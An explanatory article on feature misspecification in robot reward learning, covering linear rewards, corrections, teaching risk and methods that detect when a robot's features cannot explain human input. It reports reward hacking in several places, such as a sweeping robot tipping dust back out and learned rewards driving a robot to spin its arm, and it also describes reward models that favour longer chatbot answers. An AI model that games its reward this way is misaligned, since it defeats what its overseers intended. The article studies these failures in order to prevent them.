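# Misspecified features and human-robot representation alignment in reward learning

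## How a robot learns a reward from features

In reward learning, a robot estimates what a person wants from what that person does. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that scores each piece of behaviour, and the robot then plans the behaviour that scores highest. Designers can also write the reward function by hand, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) notes that people find it hard to write one that always leads to the behaviour they intended. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward from demonstrations, from choices between two robot motions, and from the push a person gives a robot arm that comes too close.

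Traditionally, the robot scores a situation using a short list of features rather than raw sensor readings. Each feature is a function that gives a number for one aspect of the situation, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop. The robot learns only the features' weights, which set how much each one counts. If the list lacks a distinction the person cares about, no choice of weights can express what they want. If the list includes features irrelevant to the task, the robot can give weight to one that matches the person's preferences only by coincidence. The term feature misspecification covers both failures. Representation alignment is the effort to make the robot's way of describing a situation capture the distinctions the person uses, and few others.

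### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar task, in which a person wants the arm to keep the cup away from the laptop in case the coffee spills.

The state is the physical situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the laptop. A trajectory is a sequence of states, with the actions that lead from one to the next. Suppose the robot has three features. Laptop closeness is 1 when the cup is directly above the laptop and falls to 0 at a horizontal distance of 40 centimetres. (It measures closeness rather than distance so that the value is high where the feature is most present. Bobu and colleagues do the same.) Tilt is 0 for an upright cup and 1 for a cup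 on its side. Movement is the horizontal distance, in metres, that the cup travels in a step.

To score a trajectory, the robot adds up each feature over all the states, multiplies each total by that feature's weight, and sums the results:

R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, each Φ is a feature total and each θ is a weight. The literature calls the reward linear because it is a weighted sum. In an example with invented numbers, the robot can take either of two three-step trajectories. The direct route passes over the laptop, with closeness values of 0.25, 1 and 0.25. The detour goes round it, with values of 0, 0 and 0.25.

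| Feature | Weight | Direct: total | Direct: reward | Detour: total | Detour: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop closeness | −4 | 1.5 | −6.0 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Tilt | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Movement | −5 | 0.9 | −4.5 | 1.3 | −6.5 |
| Sum | | | −10.9 | | −8.3 |

The detour's reward is 2.6 higher than the direct route's, although the detour is longer and tips the cup a little more. If the laptop weight were zero, the direct route's reward would be 2.4 higher instead. The features are the same in both cases, so the robot only needs to learn the weights here.

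A neural network could combine the features in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. Bobu and colleagues point out that the designer's choice of features would still limit which rewards the robot can learn.

### What people's input reveals about the weights

A person can supply evidence about the weights in several ways. In a demonstration, they carry out the whole task, for example by guiding the robot's arm by hand while its motors only counteract gravity. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice from every trajectory the person could have shown, an enormous set that is never listed. In a comparison, the robot presents two trajectories and the person picks one.

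A correction takes more interpretation, because the person pushes the arm sideways at one moment but the reward applies to whole trajectories. The robot has to turn the push into a trajectory. It keeps the start and end of its planned path fixed, moves the path through the point to which the person pushed the arm, and bends the rest smoothly to fit. Then it compares the feature totals of the bent path with those of the original. Jeon and colleagues extend the same reasoning to a person who switches the robot off, which implies that stopping was better than what the robot would have done next. They also extend it to the state of a room before the robot starts, where a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody wanted them there.

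With goal examples, a person gives the robot states in which the task is already complete, but does not show how to reach them. In *MURAL* (2021), the robot trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state counts as a success, and the logarithm of that probability becomes the reward. The robot uses states it reaches by itself as negative examples and retrains the classifier as its behavior improves. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) describes a method that drops the separate reward and learns directly from success examples how likely each state is to lead to success.

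For a linear reward, a preference for one trajectory over another becomes an inequality on the weights. If the person prefers the detour, then

−1.25 θ(laptop) + 0.2 θ(tilt) + 0.4 θ(movement) ≥ 0

where each coefficient is the detour's feature total minus the direct route's. This rules out half of all possible weight settings and leaves the rest. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which still uses this linear model, measured how fast different kinds of input shrink the remaining region. With five simulated inputs of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most, because one demonstration implies many inequalities and a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop implies one. With unlimited input the order changed, and comparisons narrowed it most, since they can rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would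 ever show. Even then some ambiguity remained as long as all the input came from a single environment. The analysis takes the features as given, so more input of any kind narrows the weights and never lengthens the list.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes two other weaknesses of demonstrations: a robot cannot in general identify a reward robustly from them, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

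### The photograph of a finished table

Suppose the person gives the robot a photograph of how the table should look at the end. The cup stands on a coaster to the right of the laptop, the cup's handle points towards the chair, the laptop's lid is half closed, and a spoon lies next to the cup. The person may care only about the coaster. Or they may be left-handed and care a lot about the handle, and the spoon may be there by accident. The robot can't tell from the photograph which of these is true, and each would lead it to do something different on a table with another layout.

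*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with three shapes. A demonstration ends with a triangle between a circle and a square. The goal might be to keep that left-to-right order, to place the triangle close to both shapes, or to place it close to the square alone. These goals can require different arrangements in a new scene. To narrow them down, the system generates a new arrangement that would be acceptable under one goal and wrong under another, and a person judges it.

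A picture also has gaps. *Rearrangement* (2020) notes that it doesn't specify where objects outside the frame should go, and that it is a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another. *Visual Goal Directed Meta Imitation Learning* (2022) adds that many of a picture's pixel-level details may be irrelevant or misleading. Some researchers therefore describe a goal as a range of acceptable states. Costinescu and Burschka (2025), in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, build up the permitted variation interactively from one demonstration, and Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, use a probability distribution over goals. With either method, someone still has to decide which variation is harmless. A description of the final table also doesn't show whether the cup passed over the keyboard on its way there.

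A full demonstration includes the path, but it can still be ambiguous. A person who steers round the laptop may also have held the cup upright the whole way and traced a smooth curve. Bobu and colleagues observe that a robot could equally well conclude from that one example that she likes upright cups, or curved paths in general.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

The inequality above assumes that people always pick the better option. They do not, particularly when they are wrestling a heavy arm with seven joints. Most of the work on features therefore relies on the noisily rational model, in which better behaviour is exponentially more probable:

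P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the person picks high-reward behaviour. At β = 0, every option is equally likely and the input carries no information. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the model reduces to strict inequalities again. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for something within a certain margin of the best, where a wider margin gives a lower β.

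To see the effect of β with the invented numbers, suppose the robot initially considers laptop weights of −4 and 0 equally likely, and the person then picks the detour. With β = 1, the person would make this choice 93% of the time if the weight were −4 and only 8% of the time if it were 0, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of −4 from 50% to about 92%. With β = 0.1, the same choice raises it only to 56%, because a lower β means that people make more mistakes, which makes a single choice weaker evidence. Many methods fix β in advance. Others estimate it from the person's input and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's features cannot explain what the person did.

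### Matching feature totals

Much of the field fits weights to demonstrations using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in a 2008 paper of the same name. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) The method addresses the problem that many sets of weights make the same demonstrations optimal. A set of zeros always does, since it makes everything optimal. The method considers all probability distributions over trajectories whose average feature totals equal those of the demonstrations, and picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. That distribution is the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1.

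The procedure is a loop. The robot averages the feature totals of the demonstrations, works out the average totals of the trajectories that its current weights make likely, and changes each weight in proportion to the gap:

θ ← θ + α (demonstrated totals − expected totals)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the demonstrations have an average laptop closeness of 0.3 and the robot's current weights produce an average of 1.3. The gap is −1, so with α = 0.5 the laptop weight drops by 0.5 and routes over the laptop become less likely. The update repeats until the averages agree. A robot arm has far too many possible trajectories to enumerate, so Bobu and colleagues estimate the expected totals from a sample of trajectories that score well under the current weights.

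Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest, and the researchers had the advantage of a road map that came with sensible features.

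Once the totals match, the robot provably does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, but only if that reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. For example, a robot without a laptop feature can match the demonstrated tilt and movement exactly and still carry the coffee over the keyboard.

### The person's representation and the robot's

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of over 100 papers, gives this condition a notation. A representation is everything an agent uses to describe a situation when judging it. The person's representation, φ_H, contains what matters to them for the task and leaves out most of the other things they see and hear. The robot's representation, φ_R, may be a list of features or the internal values of a neural network. The person judges behaviour through φ_H, so every demonstration,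 push or choice they give depends on it. The robot interprets that input as if the person had judged behaviour through φ_R.

If the robot's list of features lacks laptop closeness, the person's preference for the detour implies that 0.2 θ(tilt) + 0.4 θ(movement) ≥ 0, which no pair of negative weights can satisfy. The robot has to conclude that the person doesn't mind long movements, likes a tilted cup, or made a mistake. All three conclusions are false, even though the person's choice was clear.

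Designers cannot count on the two representations agreeing by themselves. Bobu and colleagues argue in the review that nobody can list in advance every feature that may matter to a person, and that a network which extracts its own features needs large amounts of varied data, which people are rarely willing to supply. They also propose a formal measure of how well φ_R captures φ_H. The mismatches themselves come in a few kinds:

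- A feature is missing, like laptop closeness above. The review's own example is a sweeping robot that earns reward for the dust it collects. It tips the dust back on the floor and sweeps it up again, because its representation contains nothing about adding dust.
- A feature is irrelevant. If the list includes distance from the window, and the person happened to pass on the window side in every demonstration, then a weight on the window explains the data as well as a weight on the laptop does. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation, and it fails once somebody moves the table.
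- A feature is too narrow or too broad. The robot may avoid the laptop when the person had all electronics in mind, in which case the phone gets no protection. Or it may avoid every object on the table, including the coaster on which it should put the cup.
- The robot has learned a feature badly. A network that saw examples only from the left side of the laptop may give closeness values that are far too low above the right-hand edge.

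A missing feature, a narrow one and a badly learned one can be hard to tell apart by watching the robot. Any of the three could make it carry a cup over a phone in the same way.

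## Choosing the starting features, and what a wrong set costs

Before anyone can teach the coffee robot, its designer has to decide what it will measure. A short hand-written list of features, such as closeness to the laptop, tilt and movement, has few weights to fit, so a handful of examples may be enough, and a person can check the list. But it may leave something out. A long list that also includes the cup's height, its distance from the window and the angle of every joint leaves out less, but each extra feature is another possible source of spurious correlations.

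The designer can also skip the list and have a neural network form its own features from camera images or joint readings, as supporters of end-to-end learning prefer. People can't read those features as they could a written list, and the network can pick up coincidences too. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. A larger model does not guarantee that the right feature is included. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds that a robot that keeps rebuilding its model to fit new input may overfit to the most recent input.

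### A push that changes the wrong weight

Corrections show most directly what a missing feature does. The standard method turns each push into a change of weights:

θ′ = θ − α (features after the push − features before the push)

The features are summed separately over the bent path and the planned path. Here θ weights a cost, which the robot tries to minimize, so the sign is opposite to that in the reward update above.

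The rule follows from two assumptions. The first is that the person's pushes follow the noisily rational model, with β fixed in advance. The second is that the true weight follows a bell curve with variance α, centered on the robot's current estimate. The formula gives the weight that best satisfies both. Bobu and colleagues point out that the rule also assumes the robot's features can explain every push.

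Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has only one feature, the cup's height above the table, and penalizes it with a weight of 0.5, so it tries to keep the cup low. The person sees the cup tilting and pushes the arm to straighten it. The push also raises the arm, which adds 1.0 to the total height along the path. With α = 0.2, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.3. The robot now penalizes height less, although the person was only correcting the tilt, and it has learned nothing about tilt. The cup will tilt again next time, and the person will push again. After three such pushes the weight is −0.1, and the robot starts to favor carrying the cup high.

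This is unintended learning, and it happens when people correct physical robot arms. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a 2018 paper that the 2020 work extends, describes a person who pushes the arm away from her body and a robot that interprets the push as information about the table. In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm once each time, sometimes about a feature the robot lacked. Those pushes still measurably changed the features it did have. When the robot learned from repeated pushes meant to keep the cup upright but knew only about distance from the table, its path began to oscillate. In a second study with 12 more participants, the fixed-β rule ended further from the desired behaviour on such tasks than an update that gives less weight to pushes the robot cannot explain.

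Pushes can have side effects even when the feature list is complete, because it is hard for a person to change only one aspect of a heavy arm's motion. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tested a simple remedy, letting each push change only one weight. On a task where several weights were wrong, the final result was better and the person had less to undo. On a task with one wrong weight, the result was mixed because the restriction protected the correct weights but slowed correction of the wrong one. The restriction would not help the robot above, which has only the height weight to change.

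### Why uncertainty about the weights does not help

A more cautious robot would keep a probability for each possible weight instead of a single estimate. This helps with noisy input when the right weight is among the candidates, but not when every candidate is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Their probabilities must add up to one, so the candidate that fits the input best gains probability even if it fits poorly.

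In another invented example, the robot considers three candidate height weights, 0, 0.5 and 1, each with a probability of one third. Under the same assumptions as before, a push that adds 1.0 to total height has a likelihood proportional to exp(−θ), which is 1, 0.61 and 0.37 for the three candidates. The probability that height does not matter rises from 33% to 51% after one push and to 92% after five. The person was straightening the cup with every push, so the robot has become nearly certain of something false. A designer who took the narrow distribution as a sign of successful learning would be misled.

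The robot would need to check whether any of its candidates explains the push, and a fixed β prevents this.

### Teaching risk

How much a missing feature costs depends on how much the person cares about it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on this for rewards that are weighted sums. Write w for the person's true weights, scaled so that the vector has length 1. Write A for the matrix that turns the full set of features into what the robot observes. Some changes in the full features make no difference to what the robot observes, and these changes form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is

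ρ(A; w) = max ⟨w, v⟩, over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1

The risk is the largest change in true reward that a one-unit change the robot can't detect can produce. A risk of 0 means that nothing the robot misses affects the reward, and a risk of 1 means that the robot misses everything that affects it.

Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the robot observes only the first feature. It misses changes in the second feature alone, so the best v is (0, 1) and the risk is 0.8. If it observed only the second feature, the risk would be 0.6. The definition also covers blended features. A robot that observes only the sum of the two features misses changes that raise one and lower the other equally, so its risk is about 0.14. One roughly right blended feature can therefore be less risky than one exact feature with the other missing.

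The number matters because of a bound. Suppose the robot imitates the teacher closely in the features it observes, so that its average totals differ from the teacher's by less than ε. Then the difference between their true rewards is less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w) · D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two ways of behaving, and σ(A) is the least amount by which A scales a visible change. More demonstrations can reduce the first term, but the second stays the same until somebody changes the features. In the two-feature example, a robot that matches the first total perfectly but ends up 2 units away from the teacher on the second loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in reward.

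Haug and colleagues give an example in which an imperfect demonstration has a better worst case than a perfect one. Five squares are in a row, with rewards rising from left to right, and the robot can observe only whether it is on the middle square. A perfect demonstration goes to the right-hand end and stays near it. To the robot this looks the same as going to the left-hand end, where the reward is lowest, so it may learn to do that. The imperfect demonstration moves back and forth between the middle square and its right-hand neighbour, and even the worst misreading of it leaves the robot near the middle. The teaching risk here is 1, since the middle square has a true weight of zero.

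Their remedy is to add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the risk most. To compute the risk, however, the teacher must know the true weights and exactly what the robot observes. A designer writing a first list knows neither, but can still apply the same idea by looking for the feature that the robot cannot observe and that matters most to the person.

### What happens when the robot optimises hard

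The teaching-risk bound applies to a robot that imitates. A robot that searches for the best-scoring behaviour can do more damage, because it may improve its score on the features it has by sacrificing something those features omit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, the person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The robot gets a fixed objective that includes some, but not all, of the attributes. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If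 the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Total value rises at first and then drops below where it started, so a designer who checked only the early results would see an improvement.

The loss in this example stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. The theorem is about cases where they can fall much further. It says that for any level of value, however low, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the person to that level or below it, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Several conditions have to hold:

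- For every level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. One way to guarantee this is for each attribute to bring less and less value per unit of resource as it grows, down to zero, with value and resource use both adding up across attributes, and with every unit of every attribute using at least some minimum of resources.
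- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot pursues the objective all the way to its limit, and nobody changes the objective or switches the robot off.

The first condition fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. If the person values the sum of two attributes and the resource limit also applies to their sum, the robot can swap one for the other forever without making the person worse off. The second condition often fails for household tasks. A coffee robot moves for a few seconds and can ruin a laptop only once, so it may do real but limited harm. For most robot arms, the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

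Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute at its present value, any gain on its objective is a real gain. But it is hard to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them. Alternatively, the person can update the objective as the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, the person can get steady improvement by including the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource and revising the selection as the situation changes.

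### What irrelevant features cost

One way to avoid harmful omissions is to include everything. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks to predict which of two simulated trajectories had the higher true reward, using 52,326 comparisons per task. The simulator labelled the comparisons using the known true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers then trained a robot on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with one trained on the true reward. In one task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, an assistive robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm.

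| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked unseen trajectories almost perfectly, but the robots trained on them still behaved poorly. Each reward gave the failing robot trained on it a higher score than the successful robot, so insufficient practice does not explain the failures. More data improved the results but did not solve the problem. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, while success at itch scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%.

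In Reacher, irrelevant features caused most of the problem. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. High speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the training examples, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but when the robot optimised the learned reward, it folded its arm and spun fast enough to turn that small reward into a large score. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features left in, and removing them all improved it drastically.

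Removing them did not help with feeding, where the problem was a relevant feature that was poorly represented. The network received the spoon's position minus the mouth's, which could be positive or negative. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so a lower value had nearly always been better. The robot therefore kept lowering the value below zero, moving the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. Using unsigned distance as the feature would have prevented this.

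Itch scratching failed for another reason. The network had all the readings it needed, but a successful scratch depends on a combination of them: contact with the right place, movement since the last contact, and limited force. Neither more data, nor a larger network, nor removing irrelevant features was enough. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

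They also tested leaving out relevant features in a separate feeding experiment. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the network received every relevant feature, but only 4.0% when it received no information about the food. In that case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot that also couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. The failure therefore came from reward learning, because the network could not learn from comparisons that the food mattered.

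Two attempted repairs failed. Penalising the robot for moving away from the training data made matters worse, and success stayed low after 50 rounds of fresh comparisons on the robot's latest behaviour. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

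Later work has found more promising repairs, mostly by adding information about why one option is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people give a reason with each comparison and ties the network's representation of a trajectory to that reason. It reports significantly less confusion than earlier methods. The error Tien and colleagues described also affects the larger reward models that developers use to train chatbots, which often favour longer answers that are no more helpful. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses this with pairs that people judge equally good, selected by how much they affect the model's reliance on irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine quality from ones such as length and style, and *Debiasing Reward Models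 by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) likewise trains only on the part of the representation that is free of the bias.

### What to put on the first list

Earlier work favored longer feature lists. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers weights from a person's orders and then does what it estimates the person would like best, even if that means disobeying. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than blind obedience. This is because the robot never carries out an order that no weights on its features can justify. For instance, a robot whose only feature is height can explain a preference for the top or bottom shelf, but if someone asks it to use the middle shelf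 because the coasters are there, no weight on height makes that the best choice.

Features vary differently here than in Reacher, which can explain why the two results seem to conflict. By default, the simulations of Milli and colleagues draw every feature value independently at random, so an irrelevant feature can't keep matching a relevant one for long. In Reacher, the features all describe one moving arm, so speed, joint angle and distance to the target change together. Real robots are much more like Reacher. An extra feature therefore does fairly little harm if the training examples vary it separately from the others, but is risky otherwise.

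For the coffee robot, this suggests starting with laptop closeness, tilt and probably distance from the person's body, because they cover what the robot could damage or the person would object to most. Height above the table is worth adding if the examples include both high and low paths with an upright cup. Raw joint angles should stay off the list, and so should distance from the window unless somebody is willing to move the table between demonstrations. Each feature should measure what the person judges, so plain distance is better than a signed difference, and "the cup has spilled" is better than the readings a network might infer it from. A language model can help draft the list, but someone still has to check it against the task.

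When a designer is unsure whether a feature matters, the case for including it is stronger if leaving it out could cause irreversible damage. The designer can then check for irrelevant features by varying them on purpose. A missing feature is harder to detect, because the first sign of it may be that a person keeps pushing the robot's arm for a reason the robot can't represent.

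## Detecting that the features cannot explain a person's input

A push that the robot's features cannot explain tends to look like a poor choice under every set of weights. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* therefore proposed in 2018 that the robot estimate β, the reliability of the person's choices, from each correction. Bobu and colleagues extended the method to demonstrations in their 2020 paper. They adapted it from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk, in which a robot trusts its predictions less when people's movements are improbable under its model.

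If the robot has the features a person cares about, at least one weight vector should make the person's input look like a good choice, and a high β fits that vector best. If a feature is missing, the input may look like a poor choice under any weights, so only a low β fits. Bobu and colleagues call the estimated β situational confidence. A low value means the robot's features explain the input badly, which can happen even when the person was careful.

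### Confidence from a demonstration

The robot keeps a probability for every combination of a weight vector θ and a value of β. After a demonstration x it updates them all with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) · exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

Here b is the probability before the demonstration and b′ is the probability after it. The sum runs over the trajectories x′ the person could have shown. The minus signs appear because θ again weights a cost.

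An invented example is small enough to work out by hand. The robot has two features, laptop closeness and tilt, and the person can show one of three trajectories:

- a detour round the laptop with a tilted cup, with costs (0, 1)
- the direct route with an upright cup, with costs (1, 0)
- the direct route with a tilted cup, with costs (1, 1)

The candidate weights are (1, 0), where only the laptop matters, and (0, 1), where only tilt matters. β is either 0.1 or 10, and each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 25%.

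If only the laptop matters and β is 10, the person picks the detour 99.99% of the time and each of the direct routes 0.0045% of the time. If β is 0.1, the choice is close to random, at 36% for the detour and 32% for each direct route. The same figures apply to the tilt weights, with the upright cup as the favourite. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Weights | β | After the detour (0, 1) | After the direct route with a tilted cup (1, 1) |
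|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop only | 10 | 59.6% | under 0.01% |
| Laptop only | 0.1 | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Tilt only | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Tilt only | 0.1 | 19.2% | 50.0% |

The detour makes sense for someone who cares about the laptop, so the robot assigns about 60% probability to those weights with a high β. A second detour would raise this to 81%. The direct route with a tilted cup is a bad choice under both candidate weight vectors, so the robot shifts more than 99.9% of the probability to β = 0.1, split evenly between the two. Perhaps the person wanted to keep the cup away from the window.

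With β fixed at 10, the robot would also have split its probability evenly between the two candidates after that last demonstration, which would have looked like ordinary uncertainty between two reasonable options. Both candidates gave the demonstration a probability of only 0.0045%, but this low probability affects the robot's inference only if it can compare β = 10 with a lower value.

In Bobu and colleagues' test, the robot finds the most probable β for each weight vector and flags the input as unexplained if all of these values are below a threshold ε. After the detour, for instance, the tilt weights fit best with β = 0.1, but the robot does not flag the input because the laptop weights fit best with β = 10.

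The comparison works only if all the weight vectors have the same length. The formula contains β and θ only as a product, so weights of (10, 0) with β = 1 predict exactly the same choices as weights of (1, 0) with β = 10. If the length could vary, the robot could fit the same input equally well with a lower β and longer weights, so a low β would not indicate that the features fail to explain the input. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict θ to vectors of length 1. For example, someone who cares equally about the laptop and tilt has weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

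For a real arm, Bobu and colleagues (2020) replace the sum over all trajectories with a sum over a sample of 1,500. They generate the sample by drawing random weights and finding a good trajectory for each. They try 19 weight vectors on three features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. They say that this sampling method has no theoretical justification but works well in practice. The calculation happens after the demonstration, so it doesn't have to be fast.

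### Twelve demonstrators in four scenarios

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. Because the researchers told participants what to pay attention to, they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. The robot had the same three features in every scenario: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

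The method worked as intended in two of the scenarios. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, which the robot could represent, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The robot could not represent people keeping the cup away from their own bodies, and in that scenario the probability spread over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to those values.

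Pooling had a different effect in the laptop scenario. The peak was at β = 100 for one good demonstration alone, but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two of them came too close to the laptop. Similarly, in the invented example, a single detour fits best with the highest β available, while ten detours and two direct routes with a tilted cup fit best with a β of about 2.3. The robot still found the right weights and was surer of them than after one demonstration. A few clumsy demonstrations can therefore lower β a great deal even when nothing is wrong with the features.

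#### False reassurance from a correlated feature

In another scenario, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but in a changed setup where some of the paths that did this also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The features were just as incomplete as before, but the test would not have detected it.

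This is the more serious of the two errors because nothing prompts anyone to look further. Bobu and colleagues note that the robot at least learns weights that let it do the original task, but that depends on the laptop staying where it is. If somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot that avoids it may carry the coffee past the person.

Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. Their demonstrations correctly gave low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations together, confidence stayed low, although it was slightly higher for the laptop weights than for the others. The demonstrations exposed the error because the participants happened to differ, and a single user who always takes the same route would not provide that variety.

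#### False alarm from a feature that is hard to demonstrate

In the remaining scenario, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for that. The feature adds up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best trajectory drops at once and then stays just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and feels more natural.

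In a made-up example, a cup starts 0.4 metres above the table and its path has five points. Dropping the cup at once gives distances of 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which total 0.4. Lowering it evenly gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which total 1.0. With a weight of 1 and β = 10, the gradual path is about 400 times less probable than the sudden one, although many people would say the gradual path is what they meant by staying close to the table.

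The posterior for a single demonstration in this scenario had no clear peak, even though the feature list included the necessary feature. All 12 demonstrations together led to the right weights with a reasonably high β. More data fixed this false alarm, but a better definition of the feature might have prevented it.

Bobu and colleagues present the four scenarios mostly as plots of the probabilities after one chosen demonstration and after all 12. The plots show how the method behaves, but not how often it would miss a feature or raise a false alarm at a particular threshold.

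### Confidence from a push

A correction needs a faster method, because the robot has to respond while the person is still holding the arm. It also contains less information than a demonstration. The main clue is whether the person used more effort than necessary. Suppose the robot measures only the cup's distance from the table. A push straight down changes that distance efficiently. If the push is mostly sideways and lowers the cup only a little, the person could have made the same change in height with much less effort, so they were probably trying to change something else.

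To turn this into an estimate, write u for the push, meaning the torques it applies to the arm's k joints, and |u|² for its effort. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person weighs the cost of the resulting path against that effort:

cost = θ·Φ(bent path) + λ|u|²

The number λ sets how much the person minds pushing. Estimating θ and β together from this model would take too long, so the method adds an assumption. It treats the person as first deciding what feature totals the path should have, and then looking for a push that produces them. All the pushes that produce the same totals have the same θ·Φ, so this term cancels when the robot compares them. What remains depends only on effort:

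P(u | Φ, β) = exp(−βλ|u|²) / ∫ exp(−βλ|ū|²) dū

The integral runs over every push ū that would have given the same feature totals. The push u* is the one among these that takes the least effort.

The integral has no simple exact form. Bobu and colleagues first extend it to all pushes, with a heavy penalty on those that change the feature totals. They then use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around its minimum at u*. The integral becomes that of a bell curve in k dimensions, which shrinks in proportion to β^(−k/2) as β grows. Taking logarithms gives

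log P ≈ −βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + (k/2) log β + constant

A higher β makes wasted effort less probable, which the first term expresses. It also concentrates the probability on pushes close to the best one, which raises the second term. The estimate of β is the value at which the two effects balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives −λ(|u|² − |u*|²) + k/(2β) = 0, and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

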